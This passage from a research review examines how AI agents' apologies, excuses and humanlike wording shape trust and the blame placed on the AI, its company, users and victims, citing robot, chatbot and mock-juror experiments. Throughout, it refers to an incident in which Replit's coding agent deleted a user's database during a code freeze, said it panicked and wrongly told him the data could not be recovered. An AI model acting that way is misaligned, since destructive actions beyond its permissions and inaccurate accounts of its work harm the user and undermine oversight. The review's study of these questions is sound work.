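*Sorry, It Was My Fault* (Zhang, 2021) reports a similar advantage for apology in a larger study. 291 students at an American university watched videos of a robot healthcare assistant answering questions about a prescription. The robot made one of three kinds of technical error, then apologized and took the blame, apologized and blamed something else, denied the error or did nothing. After errors that Zhang classed as logic failures, students who saw the robot take the blame trusted its competence more than those who saw it deny the error (8.09 against 7.29 on an 11-point scale), and also trusted its integrity more (4.66 against 4.06 on a 7-point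 scale). After semantic failures, only trust in its integrity was significantly higher, and after syntax failures neither was.

Denial is an especially poor choice for a coding agent. Kim and colleagues found that people who deny an act and are then exposed lose more trust than they would have by apologizing. A coding agent is easier to expose than an accountant whose intentions may never be proved, because the agent's commands are usually in a log that the user can open.

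Zhang also asked the students where they thought the cause of the error lay and who could have controlled it. These questions are closer to blame than questions about trust are, because people consider similar ones when they assign blame. Zhang concluded that reasoning about causes accounts for only part of the effect on trust. An apology can apparently make people trust a robot more without changing their view of why it failed.

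### Explanations that people hear as excuses

Chatbots apologize in words much closer to those of an AI agent. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, showed 162 online workers conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake with a user named Alice. It gave the wrong time for a reservation, invented a research article, or suggested nursing and teaching to Alice after she had said that she liked solving problems. Participants saw two apologies at a time and chose the one they preferred. There were three kinds:

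- The rote apology was just "I'm sorry".
- The explanatory apology added a cause. For the reservation, the chatbot wrote that it hadn't accounted for the time difference.
- The empathic apology was "I'm so sorry" and a remark about the trouble the mistake might have caused.

People preferred explanatory apologies overall, and rote ones came last. Half of those who chose an explanatory apology said they appreciated being told why the error happened. But about 12% of those who rejected one complained that the chatbot was making excuses or shifting the blame.

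The preference depended on the mistake. For the wrong reservation time, people clearly favored the explanation. For the career advice, they favored empathy, and the explanation was not reliably better than a bare "I'm sorry." The chatbot had explained that its assumption about women reflected stereotypes in its training data. Like the explanation about time zones, this gave a cause and was probably accurate, but some participants took it as a justification of sexism or an attempt to blame the data. For the invented article, no apology was clearly better than another.

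People seem to hear an explanation of what caused a mistake as information when the mistake is innocent and as an excuse when it is a moral wrong. If so, how users receive an agent's explanation depends on what they think the agent did. If an agent deletes a database and explains that it misread a query, a user who sees a technical fault may welcome the explanation, while one who sees disobedience may find it evasive. This is an extrapolation, because nobody in the study suffered a lasting loss. The chatbot corrected its mistake every time, and Alice always thanked it.

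Ashktorab and colleagues measured which apology people preferred, but a person can prefer one apology to another and blame the chatbot equally after either. They asked separately whether chatbots have control over what they do and responsibility for it, and the average answer was low, at 2.53 out of 7. In their comments, 39% of participants described chatbots as programmed code and 31% pointed to the humans who make or use them. People with these views place little blame on the chatbot to begin with, so an apology can't reduce it much. Because the question was about chatbots in general, it can't show whether any of the apologies made people think more about the humans.

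In *Trust repair in human-agent teams* (2022), participants did a task similar to a shooting game with a robotic partner that failed to notice an approaching enemy. The robot then explained the failure, expressed regret, did both or did neither. Regret was crucial to restoring trust, and the combination worked best. This is compatible with the preference for explanations that Ashktorab and colleagues found, because every chatbot apology in their study began with some form of "I'm sorry", and they never tested an explanation without an expression of regret.

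Even an expression of regret doesn't restore everyone's trust. In *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* (2022), an apology helped trust recover among civilians but not among military participants. Professional programmers might also react differently from students or hobbyists, and most of these experiments used students or online workers.

### Causes inside and outside the machine

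Replit's agent gave two causes for the deletion. It blamed itself when it said "I panicked", and partly blamed something outside itself when it said the database tool had reported no changes. A 2006 study by Kim and colleagues compared these two kinds of apology when people made them. Taking all the blame worked better after a failure of competence, while putting part of the blame on circumstances worked better after a failure of integrity.

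Research on machines suggests that the best choice also depends on how humanlike the machine is. Ashktorab and colleagues cite one study in which a machine kept more trust by blaming a fault in its own system than by blaming something else. They also cite Kim and Song, who found that humanlike agents restored trust better by pointing to an internal cause, and machinelike agents by pointing to an external one. That finding suggests that "I panicked" would work better for an agent that chats like a colleague, and the remark about the database tool for one that behaves like a utility program.

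Blame may work differently from trust. According to the Path Model, people blame an agent less for an unintentional harm if it was less able to prevent it. A misleading report from another program is a good reason to think the agent was less able to do so. An explanation that points to an outside cause might therefore reduce blame more than one that points to the agent itself, even when it restores less trust. None of these studies tested this, but it is a reason not to assume that the apology that restores the most trust also reduces blame the most.

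The word "justification" needs the same care, because researchers on robots use it loosely. Sebo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot that gave a verbal justification for failing regained trust when the consequences were less severe. Explaining a failure is usually making an excuse, so we can learn little from the result about an agent that argues it was right to break a code freeze. The result does suggest that reasons help most when little has gone wrong, so they may help less when an agent has deleted somebody's records.

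### A human reason from a robot

People may also reject an excuse because it doesn't suit a machine. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026) studied this in *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*. They analyzed answers from 292 Americans who had imagined a human or a small robot, a stranger to them, approaching them on a walk with a box of cookies. The stranger said it had been eating with friends and had some cookies left over. In some versions, it also offered to pay the participant $2 to eat one.

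Participants rated how plausible it was that the stranger had just eaten cookies with friends. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.45 when the stranger was a human and 2.75 when it was a robot. The less plausible participants found the story, the more they suspected bad intentions, the less they trusted the stranger and the less likely they were to take the cookie. The link between implausibility and suspicion was stronger for the robot.

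The excuse "I panicked" could fail in the same way. A user who thinks software can't panic won't believe it and may start to wonder what the agent or its maker is hiding, in which case the excuse would do more harm than no excuse. Sam's excuse about the virus was better suited to a computer, although the part about concentrating was not.

There are two obstacles to applying the cookie study to blame. It involved a suspiciously generous offer and no harm. And Lebrun and colleagues measured plausibility without varying it, so the causation could run the other way, with people who already distrusted the robot dismissing whatever it said. A proper test would give the same robot a plausible reason for some participants and an implausible one for others. Opinions about what machines can feel also vary a good deal, so "I panicked" may strike one user as absurd and another as perfectly reasonable.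 (The effect of emotional language on blame has its own experiments.)

### Excuses after the second failure

Most of these experiments involve a single failure, but an agent that makes one serious mistake has often made others. Lemkin had been complaining about invented data for days before the deletion. The World Economic Forum (2023) described a study in which 240 people worked with a robot that made repeated mistakes. After three mistakes, apologies, denials, explanations and promises all failed to repair trust fully. *When Robots Say No* (2025), which credits the study to Esterwood and Robert, adds that the next mistake may have come before trust had time to recover.

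A robot lost more trust when it promised to do better and then failed again than when it had said nothing after its first failure, according to an experiment cited in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026). Sam and the apologetic version of Echo both promised that it wouldn't happen again, but neither study tested the effect of breaking that promise.

According to the same paper, people trust a robot more if it tries to repair the damage, even imperfectly, than if it does nothing. Replit's agent instead told Lemkin that nobody could recover his data. People might have judged the agent more favorably if it had found the rollback feature and written nothing about panic than if it had written an excellent apology.

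### What happens to blame for the company

Even a successful apology doesn't improve every opinion of the machine. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on apologies by AI systems, cites a study by Engelhardt and Hansson in which an apology restored people's liking for a machine much more than their opinion of its intelligence. Sam and Pepper showed a similar pattern, with gains in warmth but none in perceived ability.

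People were more willing to play with Sam and to work with Pepper again, and those gains could be worth a lot to a company that depends on returning customers. An agent's apology might keep customers without persuading anyone that the company was less at fault. Lemkin soon returned to Replit, though the reasons he gave did not include the agent's apology.

The experiments above don't show whether an excuse also changes how much people blame the company. Sebo and colleagues' results give some support to the idea that an excuse lowers blame for the machine, which both rival predictions assume. The predictions differ on blame for the company, but none of these experiments both assigned an AI's excuse at random and measured that blame. Buchholz and colleagues came closest, but the only answers they offered were Sam, the participant and both. A participant who thought that the people who built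 Sam should have protected it against viruses couldn't say so.

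## What words for thoughts and feelings do to blame

When an AI agent writes "I panicked", it gives an excuse, which can reduce blame, but it also describes itself as having a mind, which can increase blame. People don't blame a sprinkler for flooding an office overnight, or make excuses for it. A night watchman who floods the office and says he panicked gets some sympathy, but people also blame him because, unlike a sprinkler, he can be expected to keep calm.

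Mind perception is psychologists' term for how far people see something as having a mind. *Features of moral consideration for artificial intelligences* summarizes 2007 research by Heather Gray and colleagues, which found two dimensions of mind perception, agency and experience. Agency is the capacity to plan and act, including self-control and memory. Experience is the capacity to feel, including fear, pain and joy. People hold things that seem high in agency responsible for what they do.

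An agent that says it panicked is claiming to have felt fear, which belongs to experience, and admitting that it lost self-control, which belongs to agency. Someone who accepts both claims should blame it less. But a user who had thought of the agent as a mere program may start to see it as something that knew the rules and broke them. Blaming the agent may also seem more worthwhile if it can feel, because retribution and deterrence depend on a capacity for remorse or suffering, as Dawtry and Callan (2023) note in *Hazardous machinery*. The excuse might therefore reduce blame among people who already blame the agent and increase it among people who had thought software couldn't be blamed.

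### A robot that says it feels guilty

Lee, Ruijten and colleagues (2021), in *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots*, compared an emotional robot with an unemotional one after both had admitted the same wrong. They ran the experiment online with 108 Americans, then online with 106 Dutch people, and then in a Dutch laboratory with another 106 participants. A small humanoid robot recounted, as its own experience, the runaway-train dilemma that Malle and Scheutz used. It said it had not diverted the train, so four miners died instead of one. Lee and colleagues chose this ending because people tend to expect a robot to save the larger number.

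The unemotional robot stated the facts and added that flipping the switch would have changed the outcome. The emotional one said, "I regret not saving their lives and I feel guilty and ashamed". In the videos, it also looked down and its eyes turned blue. On scales from 1 to 7, participants rated how much blame and how much punishment the robot deserved, and how much agency and experience it seemed to have.

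Participants saw more of both kinds of mind, experience and agency, in the emotional robot. The Americans gave it average ratings of 4.06 for experience and 5.08 for agency, compared with 2.72 and 3.95 for the unemotional robot. The two Dutch studies gave similar results. The higher agency rating suggests that "I panicked" may fail as an excuse, because an agent that talks about its feelings may also seem more able to control itself. However, this robot expressed guilt and never claimed to have lost control, so a claim of panic might lower its agency rating instead.

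Lee and colleagues did not directly compare how much blame the two robots received. They tested whether participants' ratings of the robot's mind predicted their ratings of blame and punishment:

| Study | Did perceived mind predict blame? | Did it predict punishment? |
|---|---|---|
| Americans, online | No (p = .07) | Yes (p = .004) |
| Dutch, online | No (p = .30) | Yes (p = .049) |
| Dutch, laboratory | No (p = .79) | No (p = .74) |

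The paper's title is based on this contrast. In the online studies, average blame for the deaths (3.13 and 2.59) was higher than average punishment (2.64 and 2.18), although the title could be read as saying the opposite. Lee and colleagues suggest that the laboratory result may differ because people are more careful about social norms when they are less anonymous.

They also suggest that people punish a robot because it seems unable to feel, but their figures don't fit this well. In a further analysis of the American data, participants who saw more feeling in the robot blamed it more and wanted more punishment. In the Dutch online study, seeing more feeling in the robot also went with more punishment among participants who rated its agency as average. By the published coefficients, this would reverse only for participants who rated its agency well above average. These are correlations, so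 they don't show that emotional words cause harsher judgments, but they don't support the idea that people are more lenient toward a robot that seems to feel.

In the laboratory, the emotional robot increased people's compassion more than the unemotional one did. Blame and punishment rose with anger and disgust but were unrelated to changes in compassion. An agent that writes about its feelings might therefore gain sympathy without being blamed any less. Similarly, people came to like the apologetic game partner Sam more, with no clear change in who they thought was responsible.

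### Taking the mental words out

Lee and colleagues varied how the robot felt afterwards, but an excuse such as "I panicked" describes the agent's state of mind during the act. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025) is closer to this case. It reports seven experiments in which people read about a robot or a human whose action had good or bad consequences, then rated how intentional the action was and how morally responsible the actor was.

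In 2003, the philosopher Joshua Knobe described a puzzle called the side-effect effect. In his story, a company chairman approves a profitable program and says he doesn't care how it affects the environment. If the program harms the environment, most people say he harmed it intentionally. If it helps the environment, most say he did not help it intentionally, though his attitude was the same.

When the descriptions contained words for mental states, participants held the robot more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones, but did not rate the bad actions as more intentional. For the human, both ratings were higher when the consequences were bad. After the researchers removed the mental-state words and clarified the question about responsibility, participants attributed more intention and praise to both robots and humans when the consequences were good than when they were bad.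 The suggested explanation is that people interpret actions charitably unless the text mentions a guilty state of mind.

The change in the question may account for some of the reversal. The result also applies only indirectly to excuses, because the important mental words here were incriminating. Readers who are told that someone foresaw a harm and didn't care can't interpret the act charitably. Saying that someone panicked gives them a charitable interpretation, so removing "panicked" from a story might increase blame, or change nothing if readers already assume that the deletion was an accident.

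### Making the AI the subject of the sentence

A sentence can present something as an actor without using any mental words. In Fausey and Boroditsky's study of a restaurant accident, participants blamed a diner more, and thought she should pay more, when they read that "she toppled the candle" than when they read that "the candle toppled". Other researchers have replicated the result. Replit's agent used the second kind of sentence in its earliest reply, when it wrote that something had happened that cleared the data.

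Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, applied the idea to an AI. They had 122 students at the University of South Carolina read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model that recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people went to the hospital and one died. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the instrument version, the recommendation "was generated by" Dr. A.I. The students then rated how responsible each party was, on a scale from 1 to 100. The averages were almost the same:

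| Party | Agent version | Instrument version |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| The company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| The patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

Petersen and Almor argue that these averages reveal little because the ratings were so unevenly spread. For instance, 16 students gave the AI no responsibility and 11 gave it the maximum. Petersen and Almor relied on statistical models that included each student's self-rated experience with AI. They concluded that the agent version made students with little experience hold the AI more responsible, and made students in general hold the company less responsible.

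The evidence that the framing affected blame for the AI is modest. Its effect differed between less and more experienced students (p = .032), but few had much experience (the median self-rating was 10 out of 100).

The conclusion about the company is doubtful. The company's average responsibility rating was slightly higher in the agent version, but if the conclusion were right, it should have been lower. The model's coefficients are also a problem, because they have the same signs for the company as for the AI, where they meant that inexperienced students assigned more responsibility in the agent version. If Petersen and Almor coded the two versions the same way in both models, inexperienced students also assigned more responsibility to the company in the agent version, and only the more experienced students assigned it less.

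Only the agent version had Dr. A.I. "try" to give good advice, "know" things about its users and make "an error", so any effect could come from these words instead of the AI's place in the sentence. Both versions ended with families preparing to sue the company, which may have kept the students' attention on it.

### Calling it a robot or a machine

In Dawtry and Callan's first study, 145 people each read eight short reports of accidents, half involving an "autonomous robot" and half a "machine". In one, a metal rod that the robot or machine was moving impaled a worker in the shoulder during repairs to a conveyor belt. Little else differed between the two versions, and neither gave any information about what the robot or machine had decided or felt.

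On a 7-point scale, people blamed the robot about 0.3 points more than the machine and thought it had more agency. The second study, with 143 people, found the same. It also measured perceived experience, which was close to zero for both and did not explain the difference in blame. So people can blame a machine more without thinking it feels anything. In the first study, people blamed the manager in charge of safety equally in both versions, which suggests that extra blame for a machine doesn't have to reduce the blame on anyone else.

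*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* reports a similar effect for credit. People assigned an AI more responsibility for a picture when the text described the AI as an artist rather than as an artist's tool.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, found no such effect in a larger experiment. Americans read several pages explaining either language models or recommendation systems, in humanlike or non-humanlike wording. For example, the humanlike version said that nobody fully understood how the models "think and make the decisions they do", where the other version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by their responsibility for various harms, such as a chatbot giving a restaurant customer wrong information about allergies. The humanlike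 wording did not noticeably change the ranking of any party. For the AI's ranking, the data were about seven times more likely if the wording had no effect than if it had an effect of the size Hou and colleagues considered plausible.

There are two reasons not to apply this result directly to incident reports. Everyone read the same descriptions of the harms, so the experiment tested whether humanlike language in one text affects judgments about another. The rankings may also be hard to shift. A separate group read alarming articles about AI and became much more negative about its effect on society, but their ranking of responsibility did not clearly change.

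Wording may affect blame mainly when people learn something new from it about what the machine can do, which would explain most of these results. People learn from "autonomous" that a machine acts without a human controlling it, while "thinks" may not add much to what they already believe about a chatbot. Wording could still have gradual effects, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls for controlled and long-term research on them.

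### Three descriptions of one deletion

The same incident could appear in a report in any of these forms:

- "The agent panicked and deleted the database."
- "The agent deleted the database."
- "The company's software deleted the database."

No experiment has compared these sentences, so any estimate of the effect of adding "panicked" is almost entirely extrapolation. The results of Lee and colleagues suggest that the word would make the agent seem to have more of a mind, but they don't establish any effect on blame. The Path Model predicts less blame for the agent. If both influences are real, they may partly cancel out, and an average effect close to zero could hide some readers who blamed the agent less and others who blamed it more.

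There is better evidence about replacing "the agent" with "software". Dawtry and Callan's results suggest that people would blame the software slightly less. But they compared physical machines, and their label included "autonomous". "Agent" only hints at autonomy, so the difference might be smaller. The Dr. A.I. experiment is less relevant than it seems, because the software is still the subject of the sentence and still does the deleting. A sentence closer to that experiment's instrument version would be "The database was deleted by software that the company had installed."

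The phrase "the company's" may matter more than either of these changes, because it reminds readers that somebody owns the software. None of these experiments tested such a reminder. Petersen and Almor named the company in both versions, and Dawtry and Callan brought up the manager in their questions. (Other experiments, such as one in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* that gave an AI the name Tony and a love of the guitar, examine how perceived mind affects the humans' share of blame.)

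### When the machine supplies the words

In most of these experiments, a narrator describes what the agent thought or felt, and participants have little reason to doubt it. When an agent itself says that it panicked, the user has to decide whether to believe it, so the claim should work less well as an excuse than it would coming from a narrator.

The impression of a mind may be stronger, though, when the agent is talking about itself. Petersen and Almor suggest that a chatbot might seem much less like an agent if it could not use words such as "I" and "my". Together, these points suggest that a self-excuse is more likely to increase blame than the same words from a narrator, though nobody has tested this. Developers can influence how their agents talk, and *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025) raises the open question of whether companies could deliberately use humanlike design to direct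 blame.

The robot in Lee and colleagues' experiment spoke for itself, as did the one in Banks and Koban's *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors* (2021). Their humanlike robot, Ray, first stated its rule for behavior, which was to do whatever helped itself, helped others, or was logical, good or normal. It then described seven morally ambiguous things it had done. Among 410 people who watched on video, the stated rule had no significant effect on how responsible they thought Ray was. Among 76 who met Ray in person, it affected judgments of one story out of seven, which could easily be chance. Banks and Koban suggest that people may not consider a robot a credible source on its own behavior.

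Ray gave its rule in advance and was not excusing anything, so an excuse after real harm might have more effect. A machine's description of itself might also count against it, judging by one result from the video study. Ray's stated rule affected how people judged a story in which it harmed someone to protect its friends. On a 7-point scale from bad to good, the average rating was lowest, at 3.30, when Ray had said that its rule was to help others, and about 4.3 when its rule was to help itself or to be logical. The differences between individual rules were not significant in follow-up tests. Still, if an agent has promised to be careful with a user's data and then says that it panicked, people may likewise hold the promise against it.

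## How much blame passes to the company, the user and the victim

In 2020, when Stanford Medical Center gave out its first COVID-19 vaccines, only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians received a dose. The center's leaders apologized and attributed the mistake to "very complex algorithms". Some protesting doctors chanted "Algorithm sucks", but some also held signs saying "We don't trust them." Their anger at the algorithm may have replaced some of their anger at the leaders, or added to it.

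The same uncertainty arises when people blame an AI agent more because it talks about its feelings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* warns, without experimental evidence, that treating AI as humanlike could shift responsibility away from the organizations that design and run it. Psychologists have since looked for such a shift, and their results depend a good deal on how they ask about blame.

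### Dividing a total and rating each party

Researchers can ask people to divide 100 points of responsibility among several parties, or to rate each party on its own scale. When people divide a fixed total, giving more points to the AI leaves fewer for the other parties.

Suppose a woman rates an AI's blame at 20 out of 100 and the company's at 80, on separate scales. If she instead split 100% of the blame between them in the same ratio, the AI would get 20% and the company 80%. Then she learns something that raises her rating of the AI to 40 but leaves her rating of the company at 80. The split would now be 33% and 67%, so the company's share would fall by 13 points even though she blames it as much as before.

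*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024), by the psychologist Minjoo Joo, reports three studies. In the first, 180 people each read three stories based on real incidents, such as a photo service that labeled Black men as gorillas. They rated the AI's mind, meaning how far it could plan, decide and feel, on a seven-point scale. They also divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. For each extra point of perceived mind, people gave the AI about 3.8 percentage points more responsibility and the company about 3 percentage points less. The other two shares did not fall significantly. This was only a correlation, and people may have seen more of a mind in the AI because they wanted to blame it.

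In the second study, Joo varied the description of the AI. Some of the 163 participants read about a vaccine program called Tay, described as a tall 30-year-old man who likes coffee and has a dog. Others read about a program with no such description. This time they rated each party separately, from 1 to 7. Participants blamed the humanlike AI about 0.7 points more than the plain one, but they didn't blame the other parties less and, if anything, blamed them slightly more.

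In the third study, 101 people read about an AI that had shown violent videos to a three-year-old, and again divided a fixed total of blame. The company's share was lower when the AI was "Tony", who could make intentional decisions and liked to play the guitar. The evidence for this is weak because the result only just reached significance in a one-sided test (p = .045), and the usual two-sided test would give about .09. The one-sided test was also lenient because Joo hadn't predicted which party would benefit. In every version, the company still got more of the blame than the AI.

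The company's blame therefore fell in both studies where participants divided a fixed total, but not in the study where they rated each party separately. Joo suggests that people find it harder to distinguish the parties' roles on separate scales. A simpler explanation is that when the total is fixed, assigning more blame to the AI leaves less for the company, even if nobody thinks the company is less at fault.

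Mello et al. report stronger evidence of displacement in *The effects of AI anthropomorphism on trust and responsibility*. In their first study, 309 people talked with a chatbot and trusted it more when its language was more humanlike. How well it seemed to respond to their emotions accounted for the extra trust they showed in their behavior. In the second study, 430 other people read six descriptions of an AI home assistant doing good and bad things. Humanlike descriptions increased blame for the assistant, and participants who held the assistant more responsible tended to hold its company less responsible, a strong correlation (r = −0.68).

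Mello et al. conclude that companies have a perverse incentive to make AI humanlike because doing so earns trust and deflects blame, but the correlation doesn't establish that it deflects blame. The correlation compares people who may have disagreed before they read anything. Someone who thinks software can't be responsible will give the assistant a low rating and the company a high one, however humanlike the wording. Showing that the wording protects the company would require lower ratings for the company from people who read the humanlike version.

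There is also evidence that people can blame an AI more without blaming its company less, provided they don't have to choose between the two. In the "Dr. A.I." experiment by Petersen and Almor, which used separate scales, the quarter of students with the least experience of AI rated the AI's responsibility at 60 out of 100, while the quarter with the most experience rated it at 34. Both groups rated the company similarly, at 70 and 66 respectively. Lima and colleagues likewise found no trade-off between the AI and its developer.

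### Where mock jurors put the AI's share

American juries often have to divide fault among the parties in percentages, and a larger share for one leaves less for the others. An AI can't be one of those parties because it is not a legal person, so a juror who blames the AI must assign that blame to someone else or drop it.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, by Tin Trung Nguyen and colleagues, reports an experiment on who gets the blame. They recruited 199 Americans online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, to act as mock jurors. Each juror first learned a simplified legal definition of fault. An act counted as fault only if a reasonably careful party would not have done it, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and that kind of harm was foreseeable.

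Each juror then judged two of four stories. In every story, a victim lost $100,000 and sued both the person who had used an AI system and the company that had developed and deployed it. The jurors worked in three phases:

1. They divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI.
2. They learned that the AI could not legally bear fault, and divided the total again among the other three.
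3. They learned how the law turns percentages into money, and divided the fault once more while a calculator showed who would pay what.

One of the stories resembles the Replit case. Mr. V, who runs an online electronics store, shares a web server with his neighbor Mr. U, who owns a restaurant. Mr. V manages the server but has not labeled the files and has ignored two emails recommending free backups. Mr. U gives the password to an AI system called GenAIZ and asks it to fix his slow website, without mentioning that the server also holds Mr. V's data. The AI finds the server full, assumes that order and delivery data more than a week old is irrelevant, and deletes it without asking. Most of the deleted data belongs to Mr. V.

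Nguyen and colleagues analyzed the 190 jurors who passed a check on the facts of both their stories. Of these, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one story. Jurors faulted the AI in 37% of judgments about the data loss and 40% of judgments about a leaked manuscript. The figures were 16% for a fake kidnapping and 10% for a harmful weight-loss plan, two stories in which nothing showed that the AI had caused the harm.

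One juror gave the AI 65% of the fault for the data loss because "it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", and saw no reason to blame the company separately. Another gave the AI 35% but traced its fault back to the company, noting that the AI could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it.

### Two baselines for blame that moves

When the AI is removed, at least one other party's percentage has to rise. Whether blame has "leaked" to the wrong party depends on where it should have gone, so Nguyen and colleagues compared the jurors' answers with two baselines. Let V₁, D₁, U₁ and A be the percentages that a juror first gives to the victim, the company (the deployer), the user and the AI. V₂, D₂ and U₂ are the percentages for the victim, the company and the user after the AI is removed.

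Under the *absolute baseline*, the company should take over the AI's whole share. The expected result is V₁, D₁ + A and U₁, and leakage is whatever the victim and the user gain between them:

absolute leakage = (V₂ − V₁) + (U₂ − U₁) = A − (D₂ − D₁)

Under the *proportional baseline*, the three remaining parties should keep the same ratio to one another. Multiplying each first percentage by k = 100 / (100 − A) brings the total back to 100. Leakage is what the victim and the user receive beyond that:

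proportional leakage = (V₂ − kV₁) + (U₂ − kU₁) = kD₁ − D₂

In one story, an author emails his unpublished novel to a friend who is an editor, and the friend uploads it to an AI system for feedback. The company trains the AI on users' files by default, and the AI later reproduces long excerpts for strangers. The author loses his book deal. Three jurors gave identical first answers, assigning 10% of the blame to the author (the victim), 40% to the company, 35% to the friend (the user) and 15% to the AI.

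The absolute baseline is therefore 10, 55 and 35. For the proportional baseline, k is 100/85, or about 1.18, which gives 11.8, 47.1 and 41.2. These were the jurors' second answers:

| Juror | Victim | Company | User | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P167 | 10 | 55 | 35 | 0 | −7.9 |
| P099 | 12 | 47 | 41 | 8 | 0.1 |
| P033 | 25 | 30 | 45 | 25 | 17.1 |

P167 moved the AI's whole share to the company. P099 kept the ratios among the company, the user and the victim the same, because "the people and company involved should share that responsibility". P099 therefore moved 8 of the AI's 15 points to the victim and the user on the absolute baseline, but almost none on the proportional baseline. P033 gave the victim and the user 25 more points than before, although the AI's share was only 15. The other 10 came from the company, which ended up with less fault than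 when the AI had a share.

If the law reduces the author's compensation by his percentage of the blame, he could recover up to $90,000 with P167's answer, $88,000 with P099's and $75,000 with P033's.

Jurors gave the AI some fault in 97 judgments across the experiment. Nguyen and colleagues counted leakage when the victim's or user's percentage exceeded the baseline by more than one point or a tenth of the AI's share, whichever was larger.

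| Who gained | Absolute baseline | Proportional baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Victim only | 23 | 10 |
| User only | 31 | 13 |
| Both | 17 | 3 |
| Total | 71 of 97 (73%) | 26 of 95 (27%) |

(The second column leaves out two judgments that had given the AI all the fault, because there was no ratio to preserve.)

The absolute baseline suits anyone who thinks that a company should answer for its AI as an employer answers for staff or a manufacturer for a product. The proportional baseline doesn't depend on that view, and it matches how American courts usually reallocate the share of a party that can't pay. The gap between 73% and 27% means that most of the jurors whose answers leaked in the absolute sense had kept their earlier ratios, or come close, rather than turned against the victim or the user. But keeping the ratios still makes the victim bear part of the blame for what the AI did, so a juror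 can reduce a victim's compensation without thinking any worse of him.

Some of the shift in blame may have nothing to do with the AI. No group of jurors divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the list, so we don't know how many would have changed their answers anyway. Nguyen and colleagues also deliberately made the victims in the stories careless. They intended Mr. V to deserve about half the fault for his lost data, and jurors would presumably blame a customer less if he had kept backups.

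The Path Model helps explain why fault moved where it did. In the second phase, when jurors thought one party had more of the duty and ability to prevent the harm than another, they gave that party at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons. In the data loss story, they read that the company could easily have made the AI ask before deleting files but had no duty to check whose files they were. Mr. V had promised to manage the server properly and could have backed it up. Jurors who were reassigning the AI's share of fault therefore had a reason to give some of it to Mr. V.

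In the third phase, most jurors learned a rule under which a single percentage point could decide whether the victim recovered anything, or whether the company might also have to pay the user's share. Nguyen and colleagues expected jurors to adjust their percentages to help the victim, but only 10 of 258 judgments crossed a threshold, nine of them in the victim's favor. One juror lowered Mr. V's fault from 50% to 49% and gave almost the same explanation as before. Under the rule that juror had learned, the change let Mr. V recover up to $51,000 instead of nothing.

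Nguyen and colleagues propose that when a company and a user have both been careless with generative AI, each should be liable for everything the victim is owed. The victim could then collect from the company even if the jury had shifted the AI's fault to a user with no money. They acknowledge that this wouldn't help when the jury shifts fault to the victim. In a case like Lemkin's, where the user is also the victim, fault shifted to that person in either role would reduce their compensation.

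### Why perceived mind mattered less to the jurors

At the end of the experiment, the jurors rated how far the AI systems they use in daily life can plan and control themselves (agency) and feel pleasure or pain (experience). These ratings barely predicted how much fault the jurors had given the AI. The correlations were 0.12 for agency and 0.11 for experience, and neither was clearly different from zero. In Joo's first study, the corresponding correlations were above 0.36.

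The difference probably comes from the questions. Joo asked about the mind of the AI in the story while participants were judging it. The jurors answered a general question about products they knew, and two-thirds of them gave a zero to both items about feeling. They had also just practiced applying a legal test, which directs attention to care and foreseeability. Someone can doubt that chatbots feel anything and still think GenAIZ should have asked before deleting the files.

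Joo's measure is more relevant to an agent that says it panicked, because the excuse is a claim about that agent's state at that moment. But the jurors' answers suggest that a court's instructions may weaken any effect the claim has on ordinary readers.

### The person nearest the machine

On the absolute baseline, users gained fault in 48 of the 97 judgments and victims in 40. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, gives a reason to expect users to get blame that belongs elsewhere. She studied well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage of them. In aviation, control had moved steadily from pilots to machines, while responsibility stayed with the pilots.

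A *moral crumple zone* is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The name comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator, according to a summary of the idea by EPIC, an organization that promotes ethnography. It can arise by accident or by design.

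The nearest human to an AI agent is usually the user. A user who can't program may approve dozens of commands without being able to judge them, then learn that they had approved the harmful one. Lemkin was in a similar position with Replit's shared database.

The users in the mock juror experiment fit Elish's description only partly. Mr. U had no role in managing the server and no technical skills, but he could have mentioned his neighbor's data. The editor uploaded somebody else's novel without permission. A user is a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense only when he gets more blame than his control over the events warrants, and the experiment doesn't measure that.

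Blame can also shift from people to an AI. *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents* (Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado, 2025) cites an experiment by Hohenstein and Jung on AI-assisted online conversations. When communication broke down, people blamed the AI and so kept their trust in the person they were talking to.

### People who blame themselves

People may take on more responsibility when they work with an AI than with a colleague, even without pressure from others. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 participants in total. In the first, people imagined approving bank loans with either a colleague or an AI system. They then read that an audit had found their team responsible for discriminatory lending, with no indication of who had made the mistake. They rated responsibility on a slider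 from 0 to 100, where 100 meant that they themselves were responsible. The average was 47.8 for people with an AI partner and 40.8 for those with a colleague.

In the other studies, people rated the human 9 to 13 points more responsible when an AI was present, whether they were judging themselves or another employee. It made no clear difference whether the team had falsified clients' finances or only mixed up file numbers.

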